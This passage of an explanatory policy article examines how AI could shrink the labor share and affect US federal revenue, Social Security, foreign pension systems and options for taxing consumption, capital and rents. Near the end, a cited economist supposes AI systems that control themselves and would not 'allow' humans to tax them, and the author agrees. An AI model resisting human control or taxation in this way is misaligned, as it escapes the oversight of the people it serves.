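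Voters probably wouldn't accept the lag for thirty years, since spending outside the largest benefit programs has long kept pace with GDP. Dynan and colleagues note that median income, after inflation, is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago, but the public still shows little support for raising taxes or cutting benefits. As people get richer, they seem to expect at least as much from government. Elmendorf, who co-wrote the paper and ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

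Interest rates are also uncertain. CBO expects them to rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If they didn't rise at all, debt in the first scenario would be another 12 points lower. Foreign investment in American AI companies could hold rates down, while heavy borrowing to build data centers and power plants could push them up.

### Forecasts for the next ten years

The Budget Lab at Yale has published two estimates over shorter periods. In one, from July 2026, Iselin and Nunn project up to $216 billion in extra revenue in 2030 under rapid AI growth. The gain would be about twice as large if income shares did not change, so the shift toward capital reduces revenue by roughly $216 billion. That loss is about 0.6 percent of the 2030 GDP implied by CBO's revenue baseline, which is what the formula gives for a five-point fall in the labor share.

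In this scenario the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year, according to Axios. With a slow boost from AI, federal revenue barely changes. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, and even the extra revenue from the rapid scenario would cover only about a tenth of it. Iselin told Axios that the government will be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table" unless the United States changes how it taxes capital income.

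The Budget Lab's earlier model, from May 2026, included the cost of supporting displaced workers. It used forecasts from economists and technologists in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the results for federal debt in 2035:

| | Debt in 2035, % of GDP |
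|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118 |
| AI surge, full employment | 100.3 |
| AI surge, displaced workers receive $5,500 a year | about 108 |
| AI surge, displaced workers receive about $42,000 a year | 112 |

The smaller payment is about what the government now spends on each unemployed worker, and the larger one is about what it spends on each retiree.

Most of the rise in debt from 100 to 108 percent of GDP must come from people leaving the labor force, because they no longer produce anything or pay tax on wages. Raising the payment to people AI displaces from $5,500 to $42,000 adds about four points to the debt, so the first $5,500 probably adds less than one. A government that gave them nothing would still have debt of around 107 percent of GDP. Finding them work would therefore do far more for the budget than denying them benefits, although *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*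 (Angelo, 2026) concludes that growth can reverse the rise in debt only if the government doesn't support them.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), models a once-in-a-generation productivity boom over ten years. It considers four scenarios: a conventional boom that benefits the whole economy, one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and one that combines all three. The conventional boom cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. But AI could also bring costs that an ordinary boom wouldn't, and these could offset more than half of the gain.

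Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives figures for several of these costs. The conventional boom improves the budget by $2.2 trillion in 2036. In the disruptive scenarios:

- Better medicine adds 3 million people of retirement age, who draw Social Security and Medicare.
- About 6 million fewer people are working, a drop similar to the one during the pandemic but probably permanent.
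- Higher interest rates add around $60 billion to the cost of the debt.
- An arms race in AI adds over $350 billion to defense spending, spread over the decade.

The remaining cost is the shift of income from labor to capital, which together with the loss of workers probably accounts for most of the damage. At the Budget Lab's figure of about $42,000 per retiree, 3 million more retirees would cost around $130 billion a year. Adding interest and a year of extra defense spending brings the total to perhaps $250 billion, well under half of the $2.2 trillion in damage.

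The 1990s are a partial counterexample to the worry that revenue falls when income moves from wages to capital. Bove cites earlier Brookings research finding that the internet boom raised federal revenue by about 2.2 percent of GDP, mainly through capital gains taxes. Investors who sell shares during a boom pay tax on years of accumulated gains at once. The increase in revenue disappeared within a decade. An AI boom could also raise revenue temporarily, which would make the loss from a falling labor share hard to see in the budget data.

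### RAND's four cases

Price and Suresh reach a much gloomier conclusion. They ask what happens to federal revenue if AI replaces all human labor, and if it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. For each case they consider four combinations, based on whether displaced workers find other jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices or competition forces them to sell AI for about what it costs to run.

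An invented example shows how the two questions interact. An economy produces $1,000 billion, of which $600 billion is labor income and $400 billion is capital income. The tax rates are again 25.9 and 15 percent, so the government collects $215 billion. AI then takes over work that used to cost $60 billion, a tenth of all wages, and costs almost nothing to run. Revenue becomes:

| | Displaced workers find similar jobs | They find no work |
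|---|---|---|
| AI companies charge as much as the workers did | $224 billion | $209 billion |
| Competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost | $215 billion | $200 billion |

Under monopoly, the $60 billion of lost wages becomes profit, which the government taxes at a lower rate than wages. If AI is cheap, customers get the $60 billion as untaxed savings. If displaced workers find no other work, the government therefore loses $6.5 billion in revenue under monopoly and $15.5 billion with cheap AI. If monopoly profits were taxed at the 28 percent rate that Dynan and colleagues estimate for rents, revenue would be about $217 billion, slightly more than at the start.

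Cheap AI does less harm to public finances in real terms than in dollars. In the bottom-right case, the economy produces as much as before but sells it for $940 billion, so prices have dropped by 6 percent. The government's $200 billion buys what $213 billion used to, and revenue is 21.3 percent of GDP, compared with 20.9 percent in the monopoly case above it. The damage comes from obligations that don't shrink when prices fall, such as Social Security benefits and the national debt. A debt equal to GDP would rise to 106 percent of GDP without any new borrowing.

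So RAND's warning about cheap AI depends partly on the central bank. If the bank kept the general price level steady, revenue in this example would be about $213 billion, and at a 15 percent tax rate on profits, cheap AI would be better for the budget than monopoly. Price and Suresh recommend stabilizing demand this way, but cautiously, because some methods would add to the debt. They also expect cheap AI to undercut many existing firms and wipe out their profits, which would make the dollar loss larger than in the example.

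Even the left-hand column may be optimistic in the short run. Price and Suresh find that when displaced workers get jobs at similar pay, the shock to the budget is still equivalent to that of a recession.

### Why RAND's results look worse

Tax rates explain little of the disagreement. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor, so they think the government collects about half as much from a dollar of profit as from a dollar of wages. Dynan and colleagues' 15 percent gives a similar ratio, since it is a little more than half of 25.9 percent.

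The studies differ partly in where they start. The Yale, Brookings and Dynan models start with a productivity boom and then subtract the cost of disruption, while Price and Suresh start with the lost jobs and ask whether taxes on profits can replace the taxes those workers paid. In the ten-point example, the same fall in the labor share can raise revenue by 14 percent or cut it by 5 percent, depending on how much growth comes with it.

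The studies also differ on who would lose work. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a RAND brief based on the same framework, Wenger (2026) estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with the heaviest losses among lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals. Dynan and colleagues suggest that AI might instead mostly displace low-paid people. In that case, the workers' average income tax rate may be no higher than the rate on capital, and moving their income to capital might cost the government little.

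How much the displaced workers earn could matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose AI displaces 10 percent of hours, nobody finds new work, and the economy stays the same size. If the displaced workers earn average pay, and wages are taxed at 25.9 percent and capital income at 15 percent, the loss is about 0.65 percent of GDP. If they earn twice the average and their wages are taxed at 35 percent, the loss is 2.4 percent of GDP. The evidence that AI has so far mostly affected beginners doesn't settle which case is more likely, because its effect on beginners in well-paid occupations may be an early sign of losses among their senior colleagues.

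RAND reports revenue, while Dynan and colleagues and the Budget Lab's May study report debt. Debt can fall while revenue hardly improves if spending grows more slowly than the economy. Other RAND work is more hopeful about debt. *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* describes potential improvements in both productivity and the federal debt, but describes the effect on jobs as hard to predict.

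For the next decade, the growth models seem the better guide to American revenue in dollars, provided that AI raises output as much as it does in those models. RAND's results are more relevant if AI becomes just cheap enough to replace well-paid workers without making the economy much larger. The government would then lose those workers' taxes, with little growth to make up for the loss.

### Britain and the rest of the OECD

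American models may be a poor guide for countries that buy most of their AI from abroad. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), a fifty-year outlook from Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, discusses AI's effect on the labor share as a long-term pressure on tax receipts.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the revenue loss for an average OECD country, where taxes take about 35 percent of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage. If the labor share fell by ten points and the government taxed the new profits at 15 percent, it would lose revenue equal to about 2 percent of GDP. If the profits went abroad and it could not tax them, it would lose 3.5 percent, about three times the American figure, partly because the OECD rate covers all levels of government while the American rate is only federal.

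In the worst case in Ieong and colleagues, an average OECD country loses 15 percent of its tax revenue over ten years. With revenue at 34 percent of GDP, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. For a loss that large, the labor share would have to be about 15 points lower on average over the decade if all the lost wages became untaxed foreign profits, or about 25 points lower if the profits stayed at home. The 15-point drop is close to the one in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, so the worst case requires very rapid change even if all the profits leave the country.

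Support for displaced workers makes up nearly half of the total shortfall in that case. It adds more than 4 percent of GDP a year, raising the shortfall from 15 to 28 percent of revenue. In the Budget Lab's model, where a few million Americans leave the labor force, even paying displaced workers as much as retirees added only about four points to the debt over the whole period. The cost of benefits depends on how many people are displaced, and in severe cases it can nearly match the lost tax revenue.

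## What a falling labor share does to pensions

A pay-as-you-go pension pays today's retirees from current workers' contributions, so it depends on wages more directly than most public spending does. Higher corporate tax receipts don't help it unless lawmakers transfer the money to the pension system. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) reports that labor income is the main source of money for social protection in most member countries, and identifies pressure on that source from shrinking working-age populations and from technology that may replace workers.

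### What has to balance

In a year when a pension fund neither saves nor draws on savings,

contribution rate × taxed wages = average benefit × number of pensioners

Taxed wages are GDP times the labor share times the fraction of labor income that the contribution reaches. Dividing by GDP gives

pension spending ÷ GDP = contribution rate × taxed fraction × labor share

Suppose the labor share falls from 57 to 47 percent of GDP and the same fraction of labor income is taxed. Contributions then fall by about 18 percent relative to GDP. To keep pensions at their old share of GDP, the American contribution rate of 12.4 percent would have to rise to about 15 percent (12.4 × 57/47).

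Whether the fund needs that extra money depends on what benefits follow. Writing taxed wages as the average taxed wage times the number of workers turns the first equation into

contribution rate needed = (average benefit ÷ average taxed wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

If owners of capital receive all the growth from AI while pay and employment hold steady, the labor share falls, but a pension fund whose benefits follow wages is no worse off. Its pensioners and the workers who support them both fall behind the owners of capital. The fund runs short only if pay falls relative to benefits or if fewer people work for each pensioner.

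American Social Security had 38 beneficiaries per 100 workers in 2025, and the average benefit is about 40 percent of the average taxed wage, so the program costs a little over 15 percent of taxed pay. If AI put a tenth of workers out of work permanently, the cost would rise to about 17 percent. It would rise by the same amount if everyone kept their jobs but pay fell by a tenth and benefits stayed the same. The increase from lower pay would fade as people retired with benefits based on that pay, but the increase from job losses would last much longer.

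### Social Security's rules and its 2034 deadline

American employees and employers each pay Social Security 6.2 percent of wages up to a cap, which is $184,500 in 2026. To set a worker's benefit, the government uses the 35 years with the highest earnings, after scaling up earlier earnings by the growth in average wages until the worker turns 60. The formula replaces a larger fraction of low earnings than of high ones. From age 62, the benefit rises only with consumer prices. Someone who retires after a long boom in wages therefore gets a larger benefit because of it, while a 90-year-old gets almost nothing from the past three decades of wage growth.

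Social Security already spends more than it receives. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the official annual projection, puts the program's 2025 income at $1,449 billion and its costs at $1,609 billion. Reserves from earlier surpluses covered the difference and stood at $2,561 billion at the end of the year. The Trustees expect the combined retirement and disability reserves to run out in 2034. Incoming revenue would then pay 83 percent of benefits, falling to 65 percent by 2100, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026). The retirement fund alone would run out in 2032, and it could use the disability fund's money only if Congress changed the law.

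The Trustees publish a central projection along with an optimistic and a pessimistic one.

| | Optimistic | Central | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run productivity growth per year | 1.93% | 1.63% | 1.33% |
| Long-run unemployment | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Labor share from 2035 | 62.0% | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Workers per beneficiary in 2100 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Combined reserves run out | 2048 | 2034 | 2032 |

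On the Trustees' measure, which counts all self-employment income as labor income, the labor share was 58.0 percent in 2025. The third row is surprising because even in the pessimistic projection, the share rises by 2.5 percentage points over the next decade and then stays constant. None of the three projections includes a further fall.

The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) explains that the Trustees expect labor's share of output to recover because they believe the shares going to labor and capital tend to be stable in the long run. Labor's share averaged 62.1 percent between 1969 and 2019, which gives this belief some support, but the same document shows the share shrinking by about a third of a percent a year from 1999 to 2024. The assumed recovery adds roughly half a percentage point a year to projected wage growth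 through 2035, nearly a third of the real growth in covered wages that the Trustees expect.

The document does consider AI's effect on productivity. The actuaries write that if AI speeds up growth for a time, it will help lift productivity growth from its slow recent pace to the long-run average they already assume. The central projection therefore allows for AI's benefits to productivity but leaves out its possible effect on labor's share.

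### How far AI could move the date

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. If the labor share stayed at 58 percent and GDP grew as the Trustees expect, the reserves would run out less than a year early, and revenue would then cover about 79 percent of benefits. If the share fell by ten points between now and 2035, the money would last until about the middle of 2032. Revenue would cover around 71 percent of benefits at that point and 65 percent by 2035. (These figures ignore the slightly lower benefits of people who retire in the meantime.)

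The date the reserves run out hardly moves because it is already so close and the reserves equal only about 18 months of spending. AI would mostly change the size of the benefit cut that follows.

Faster wage growth improves the program's finances because it raises tax receipts at once but doesn't raise the benefits of people already retired. The long-run gain depends on how long ago the average pensioner's benefit stopped following wages. If that was 14 years ago, an extra percentage point of real wage growth every year would eventually cut costs relative to taxed pay by about 13 percent. The Trustees expect costs of 20.0 percent of taxed pay and income of 13.5 percent in 2100, so a cut of that size would close about 40 percent of that year's gap.

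Published forecasts are much more modest. O'Brien (2025), in *How AI Could Cause Social Security to Run Out of Money Sooner*, reports an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that higher wages from AI would close 4 percent of the 75-year shortfall. The estimate is small mostly because the group expects AI to permanently raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.04 percentage points. Forecasts of job losses a year ago were also modest. Goldman Sachs thought 2.5 percent of American jobs were at risk, and losing them would raise Social Security's cost by about 0.4 percent of taxed pay. AI has advanced quickly since then, and both forecasts may prove far too low.

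Aging is still the larger problem. The Trustees expect beneficiaries per 100 workers to rise from 38 to 54 by 2085, which would raise the required contribution rate by 42 percent. A ten-point fall in the labor share would raise it by 21 percent, even if pensions had to keep their full share of GDP. This year the Trustees lowered their assumption about births from 1.90 to 1.75 per woman, and the 75-year shortfall grew from 3.82 to 4.42 percent of taxed pay even though their wage forecast for the next decade had improved. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck* argues that the wage base, more than the birth rate, has departed from what the program's designers expected. This gives demographics too little weight in explaining the current shortfall, though it may explain the next one well.

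### Why unequal pay matters too

Social Security can lose revenue even if total wages don't fall. Suppose nine workers earn $60,000 each and a tenth earns $300,000. They earn $840,000 together, of which $724,500 is below the cap on taxable wages. AI then makes the tenth worker more valuable and the others less so, and $4,000 in pay moves from each of the nine to the tenth. Total and average pay don't change, so the cap, which follows average pay, doesn't move. But taxed wages drop to $688,500, and contributions fall by 5 percent.

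Something similar happened between 1983 and 2000, when the share of covered earnings below the cap fell from 89.6 to 82.6 percent as finance expanded and companies paid executives in stock options. The share has been roughly stable since and was 83.3 percent in 2024. The pandemic lowered it to 80.4 percent in 2021, partly because low-paid workers lost the most earnings. AI could have the same effect if it mainly displaces low-paid workers.

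If AI mainly lowers the pay of highly paid professionals, the pension fund may lose little revenue. A lawyer whose salary drops from $300,000 to $184,500 contributes as much as before but pays much less income tax. The displacement that does the most damage to the rest of the federal budget could be among the least harmful to Social Security, as long as the lawyer keeps working. If she stops, the fund loses almost $23,000 a year.

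Social Security's actuaries estimate that raising the cap on taxable earnings until it again covers 90 percent of earnings would close 22 percent of the program's long-run shortfall, or 28 percent if workers got no extra benefits for the newly taxed earnings, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking. But this would raise taxes on the wages of doctors and engineers, not on capital gains, so it would not recover revenue lost when income stops being paid as wages. Raising the contribution rate to 16.65 percent would close the whole shortfall on current assumptions. If the labor share fell from 57 to 47 percent and benefits stayed the same share of GDP, the rate would have to be about 20 percent.

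### The same shock in other pension systems

Other countries' rules would spread the loss differently. The table shows two versions of an economy of constant size in which the labor share falls from 57 to 47 percent. In the first, everyone keeps a job and pay falls by 18 percent. In the second, pay stays the same and 18 percent of workers permanently lose their jobs.

| Design | Who bears the loss if pay falls | Who bears it if jobs disappear |
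|---|---|---|
| American Social Security | The reserves, then all retirees at once | The same, with a gap that lasts for decades |
| German points | Mostly workers and taxpayers, while pensions freeze | Mostly workers, with pensioners taking a smaller part |
| Swedish notional accounts | Workers and pensioners, almost at once | Workers and pensioners, after a delay |
| Italian notional accounts | The treasury, for decades | The treasury, for decades |
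| Tax-financed basic pension | Pensioners, as the benefit follows wages down | Taxpayers in general |
| Funded pension that owns shares | People still saving, who can put less aside | People who lose work before they have saved much |

In Germany, a worker earns one pension point for each year on average pay, and a retiree's pension is the number of points times the current value of a point. That value follows average wages, but the law doesn't let pensions fall in euros, so a drop in pay would freeze them. When the number of pensioners per contributor rises, the formula passes about a quarter of the change on to pensioners. In the version with lost jobs, the value of a point would fall by around 5 percent relative to wages, and the contribution rate would have to rise from 18.6 percent to about 21 percent, leaving aside the federal subsidy. Pensioners would lose little through 2031, however,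 because a law passed in December 2025 holds the standard pension at 48 percent of average earnings until then, at federal taxpayers' expense.

Sweden fixes the contribution rate and lets benefits adjust. Workers pay 16 percent of their earnings into notional accounts, which record contributions like a bank balance although the government spends the money on current pensions. Balances and pensions grow with average income, so if pay fell, both would fall. Lost jobs wouldn't lower average income, but they would leave the system owing more than it could expect to collect. An automatic brake would then slow the growth of every account and pension until the system could cover what it owed. After the financial crisis of 2008, the brake reduced pensions in 2010, 2011 and 2014. Swedish politicians don't have to vote for such a cut, and workers and retirees share it, but retirees have little time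 to prepare.

Italy's notional accounts look similar but grow with GDP, averaged over five years, instead of wages. If AI makes the economy grow and all the gains go to capital, the labor share falls and the accounts grow faster than the wages whose contributions fund them. Italian workers would in effect own a claim on AI's growth, and the treasury would have to cover the shortfall with other taxes.

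New Zealand funds its public pension from general taxes, with no dedicated contributions. It pays a flat amount, tied to the average after-tax wage, to nearly everyone over 65 who has lived there long enough. At the tax rates used earlier, 30 percent on labor income and 15 percent on capital income, the ten-point shift would cut general revenue by about 6 percent, compared with 18 percent for contributions. Pensions, hospitals and schools would all have to be funded from that smaller revenue.

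Funded pensions are the only design here that gains directly. In the example, capital income rises 23 percent, from 43 to 53 percent of GDP, so a retiree who owned a representative portion of the country's capital would be better off. Someone who drew half a pension from a wage levy and half from shares would receive about the same total as before, which is a good argument for having both. Sweden does this on a small scale, by investing another 2.5 percent of earnings in individual accounts.

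Moving from a pay-as-you-go system to a funded one is harder because the generation that makes the switch has to pay for its parents' pensions while saving for its own, and it would have to do both while wages were under pressure. Investors may also bid up shares in AI companies long before the profits arrive, so people who start saving late would pay more for the same income. In the United States, private retirement savings belong mostly to wealthier people. A sovereign wealth fund could spread ownership more evenly, but the state would first have to acquire the shares.

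### The pull of general revenue

Many governments are reviewing how they pay for social programs, according to the OECD. *Financing Social Protection in OECD Countries* (Immervoll 2024) found that earmarked revenue, which the law reserves for a particular purpose, pays for most social spending in many member countries. France began to loosen the tie between social funding and wages in 1991, when it introduced a social levy that also falls on pensions and capital income. The OECD's *Megatrends and the Future of Social Protection* notes that self-employed people have less access to social insurance and often rely on benefits funded by general revenue.

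There is also an economic case for the change. *Social security contributions* (2017), a paper for the Dutch pension research network Netspar, cites studies suggesting that employers bear at least a third of taxes on labor as higher wage costs. On that estimate, raising the American rate from 12.4 to 15 percent would make a worker nearly 1 percent more expensive, which would slightly encourage employers to automate when labor's share of income is already falling.

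So far, though, governments have mostly kept taxing work. Relative to GDP, social security contributions rose in 26 of the 36 OECD countries with data for 2024, and income tax rose in 28 (OECD, 2025).

Voters give them little room for either approach. *Preferences for social protection to promote economic growth* (OECD, 2025) reports that people in the OECD's 2024 survey of 27 countries were becoming less willing to pay more for social programs. A clear majority preferred to deal with aging by getting more people into work, according to Frey's *More Effective Social Protection for Stronger Economic Growth*. That is sensible when workers are scarce, but it won't help if AI leaves too few jobs.

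### What Roosevelt wanted from the payroll tax

In 1941 an adviser told President Franklin Roosevelt that paying for Social Security with a payroll tax had been a mistake. Roosevelt conceded the economic argument, but said the tax was there to give workers "a legal, moral, and political right to collect their pensions" and that with it, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program."

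Congress can change Social Security benefits at any time, even for workers who have paid contributions. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a law that took benefits away from a man deported for past membership of the Communist Party, although he had paid in for 19 years. German workers are better protected. Since 1980, their constitutional court has treated pension entitlements as property, largely because people earn them through their own contributions. Funding German pensions from general taxation instead might therefore weaken their legal protection as well as their political support.

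The political claim to a pension has held up well in the United States. Almost everyone pays in and expects to collect, so cutting benefits looks like breaking a promise. The Netspar paper finds that when people can see what their contributions buy, they treat them more like a price than a tax, and the contributions discourage work less. A country that replaced contributions with general revenue could lose both advantages, and pensions would have to compete with other spending in every year's budget.

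It is less clear how much political support pensions would lose if contributions no longer funded them. Congress cut the employee's payroll tax by two percentage points in 2011 and 2012, replaced the money from general revenue, and left entitlements unchanged. General revenue also pays for about three-quarters of Medicare's coverage of doctors' bills, which is politically hard to cut. New Zealand's pension has lasted for decades without contributions. People seem to defend a benefit that nearly everyone receives, whoever paid for it. Earmarking is also risky, because a program that can spend only its own money faces an automatic cut when its reserves run out, as Social Security does in 2034.

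Roosevelt's argument also assumes that most people have wages to contribute from. An American generally needs about ten years of covered work to qualify for a retirement benefit. If AI keeps many people out of work for much of their lives, contributions will protect the pensions of those who had jobs, but everyone else will have no claim to one. A government could credit them with contributions they never made, as many countries already do for parents and the unemployed, but general revenue would have to pay for the credits.

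## Whether governments can tax capital, rents and consumption instead

If taxes on wages raise less money, governments will have to fund pensions, hospitals and schools from other sources. They can tax the income that no longer goes to workers, either as profit or when its owners spend it, or they can own some of the companies that earn it. The tax rates needed are lower than one might guess, but the income is harder to collect.

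### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes first. Their case rests on an equivalence that isn't obvious. A consumption tax whose rate never changes has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on the wealth people already own. Over a lifetime, and measured in today's money, people can spend what they own plus what they earn from work. With a consumption tax at rate *c*,

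(1 + *c*) × lifetime consumption = existing wealth + lifetime wages

Dividing both sides by 1 + *c* shows that the tax shrinks the buying power of wealth and wages by the same fraction, *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). At a rate of 25 percent, that fraction is a fifth. A worker who earns $50,000 and spends it all gets $40,000 of goods, just as under a 20 percent wage tax. A retiree with $500,000 in savings can buy $400,000 of goods, and if she waits until the savings double, the tax still takes a fifth. The tax therefore falls on owners of capital without penalizing them for investing. People who borrow against their shares to avoid selling them also pay it on whatever they buy with the loan.

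The hidden tax on existing wealth keeps revenue coming in when wages shrink. It is also the part people would resent most, because many retirees saved out of wages the government had already taxed. The equivalence holds only if people expect the rate to stay constant. If they expect it to rise, they have a reason to spend now instead of investing.

American governments at all levels collect about 25 percent of GDP in tax, and consumption is about two-thirds of income. Korinek and Lockwood use these figures to estimate that a consumption tax replacing every other tax would need a rate of roughly 37.5 percent. A flat tax on personal income would need a rate of about 31 percent. Neither estimate allows for exemptions or evasion. If a third of consumption escaped the tax, the consumption tax rate would have to be 56 percent. The highest standard VAT rate in the European Union is Hungary's 27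 percent, which Hungary charges alongside many other taxes.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the shift to taxing consumption would be less of a shock than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and Americans can deduct much of what they save, so for most households the income tax already works rather like a tax on spending. Growth could also lower the required tax rate. If output and consumption tripled while real government spending stayed the same, the 37.5 percent rate would drop to 12.5 percent. But the European evidence suggests that voters would want much of that growth spent on public services.

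Consumption taxes also take a larger share of income from people who spend everything they earn. A government can offset this with equal payments to everyone or with exemptions based on income. Lockwood acknowledges in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that such exemptions have little political support in the United States.

### If nobody consumes the output

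A consumption tax fails if people consume only a small part of what the economy produces. The owners of AI companies may already have everything they want and put nearly all their profits into more chips, power plants and robots. The table shows the tax rate needed to raise 25 percent of GDP as consumption shrinks as a share of GDP.

| Consumption, % of GDP | Tax rate needed | Tax as a share of each dollar spent |
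|---|---|---|
| 67 | 37.5% | 27% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 25 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 250% | 71% |

By the last row, many of the remaining consumers might be living on government payments, and the tax would mostly take back money the government had just handed out.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose changing taxes in stages:

| Stage | Main instruments |
|---|---|
| Before work loses its importance | Public investment funds, wider ownership of AI companies, and "windfall clauses", in which companies promise to share exceptional profits |
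| People earn little from work but still do most of the consuming | Consumption taxes, including on AI services people buy, with taxes on capital income in support |
| AI systems absorb most of the output | Direct taxes on AI capital, including computing power and robots |

They would tax rents throughout, and more heavily as capital's share grows. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, as the Korinek and Lockwood summary for Brookings discloses. Anthropic had no say in the analysis.)

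For the last stage, they compare the tax to harvesting a tree that is still growing. Suppose AI systems own $100 billion of capital, which grows to $120 billion after a year, net of what the systems use for their own purposes.

1. The government takes a fraction *t* of the $120 billion for people to consume. The rest stays invested and grows by another 20 percent.
2. After *n* years, people's consumption is proportional to *t* × (1 − *t*)^*n*, so a higher rate gives them more now and less in every later year.
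3. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, the best rate is 1 minus the weight that people give next year's welfare compared with this year's. With a weight of 0.96, that is 4 percent.

The 4 percent tax applies to everything the AI systems own, so here it takes $4.8 billion, about a quarter of the year's growth. The rate also depends on how quickly extra dollars lose their value as people get richer. If they lose it faster, the rate rises to about 11 percent, because it makes less sense to leave money growing for descendants who will be far richer anyway. That would take about two-thirds of the growth.

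Weinzierl questions the premise. If people still control the AI, he argues, they would be so rich that losing a little investment would hardly matter, and taxing the AI's owners might be worthwhile just to keep the public's faith in the system. If AI systems control themselves, he asks why they would "allow" anyone to tax them. The second objection seems right, and it means the 4 percent rule is useful mainly when humans own the machines but consume very little of the machines' output.

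Weinzierl also worries more about displaced workers than about tax design. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives an equal payment. Weinzierl would rather spend consumption tax revenue on large subsidies for work, including meaningful work that the market doesn't pay for.

### Taxing the return on capital

Many economists would leave the normal return untaxed, because a tax on it takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they save. Someone who invests $100 at 5 percent has $432 after 30 years. If the government takes 30 percent of the return each year, the saver has $281, or 35 percent less. After 60 years, the loss is 58 percent. Someone who spends the $100 at once loses nothing. Korinek and Lockwood show that in their model a government could abolish such a tax, raise the consumption tax to replace the revenue, and leave everyone at least as well off.

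That result needs fairly special conditions. For instance, people must be able to borrow freely, and their earning power must not change over time. The conclusion also reverses if evasion or politics keeps the consumption tax too low. A small tax on capital income then reduces inequality substantially and barely discourages saving, so the best rate is above zero. The best rate is higher still if the government can't tell normal returns from rents, because part of the tax then falls on rents, which would exist anyway.

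The tax rate on capital wouldn't have to be very high. At the American rates used earlier, 25.9 percent on labor and 15 percent on capital, a government could keep revenue constant relative to GDP by raising the capital rate to 17 percent if labor's share fell from 60 to 50 percent, or to 21 percent if it fell to 10 percent. In a country that taxes labor at 35 percent, the same fall to 10 percent would require a capital rate of 26 percent. But these are effective rates, and so far governments have struggled to collect even much lower ones.

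One reason is the immediate write-off, which the United States made permanent in 2025. It lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. Suppose the normal return is 6 percent, and a company spends $100 million on chips that last a year and bring in $106 million.

- The deduction saves $21 million in corporate tax, so the company's own outlay is $79 million. A year later it pays 21 percent of $106 million and keeps $83.7 million, a return of 6 percent. The tax hasn't reduced its return at all.
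- If the chips bring in $115 million, the company pays $1.9 million more, which is 21 percent of the extra $9 million. The tax falls only on the rent.
- If the company borrows the $79 million at 6 percent and deducts the interest, it saves another $1 million. A project that only broke even before tax now makes money at public expense.

The write-off alone is therefore close to the policy recommended by economists who want to tax only rents. The leak comes from combining it with the interest deduction. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) finds that the American tax code subsidizes corporate borrowing for AI data centers and so encourages companies to take on risky debt. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), from the left-leaning think tank ITEP, is more critical of write-offs. It compares a $500,000 machine, which a company can deduct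 at once, with a worker paid $500,000 over ten years, whose pay it deducts year by year. But a company that pays cash for the machine deducts the money when it spends it, as it does with wages, so the comparison is fair mainly when the company borrows and deducts the cost years before repaying the loan. The bias against workers is clearer in the treatment of training, because the law caps the deduction for it, as the Tax Foundation points out.

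Big technology companies pay very little tax while they are investing heavily. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) cites ITEP figures that put effective federal rates at 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a statutory 21 percent. These four and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Some of the tax is only deferred, because a company that deducts the cost of a chip today can't deduct it again next year. But as long as investment keeps growing, new deductions replace the old ones.

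The second leak is the untaxed gain on shares that owners never sell. Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax very rich people's gains on traded shares every year. They would pay tax on hard-to-value assets when they sold them, plus a charge for the delay. Taxing paper gains also requires a rule for losses, such as when an AI stock doubles one year and halves the next.

Many shareholders in American companies don't pay US capital gains tax. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated in 2020 that taxable accounts held only about a quarter of US corporate stock. Foreigners and retirement accounts held most of the rest. A higher capital gains tax would not reach those owners, but a corporate tax reduces profits before anyone receives them. Wamhoff and colleagues recommend a stronger corporate tax as a backstop for a similar reason.

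### Taxing rents

In theory, a tax on rents does not reduce investment, because investors would have gone ahead for a lower return. Land is the classic example, since nobody produces it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that AI may add others, including radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate.

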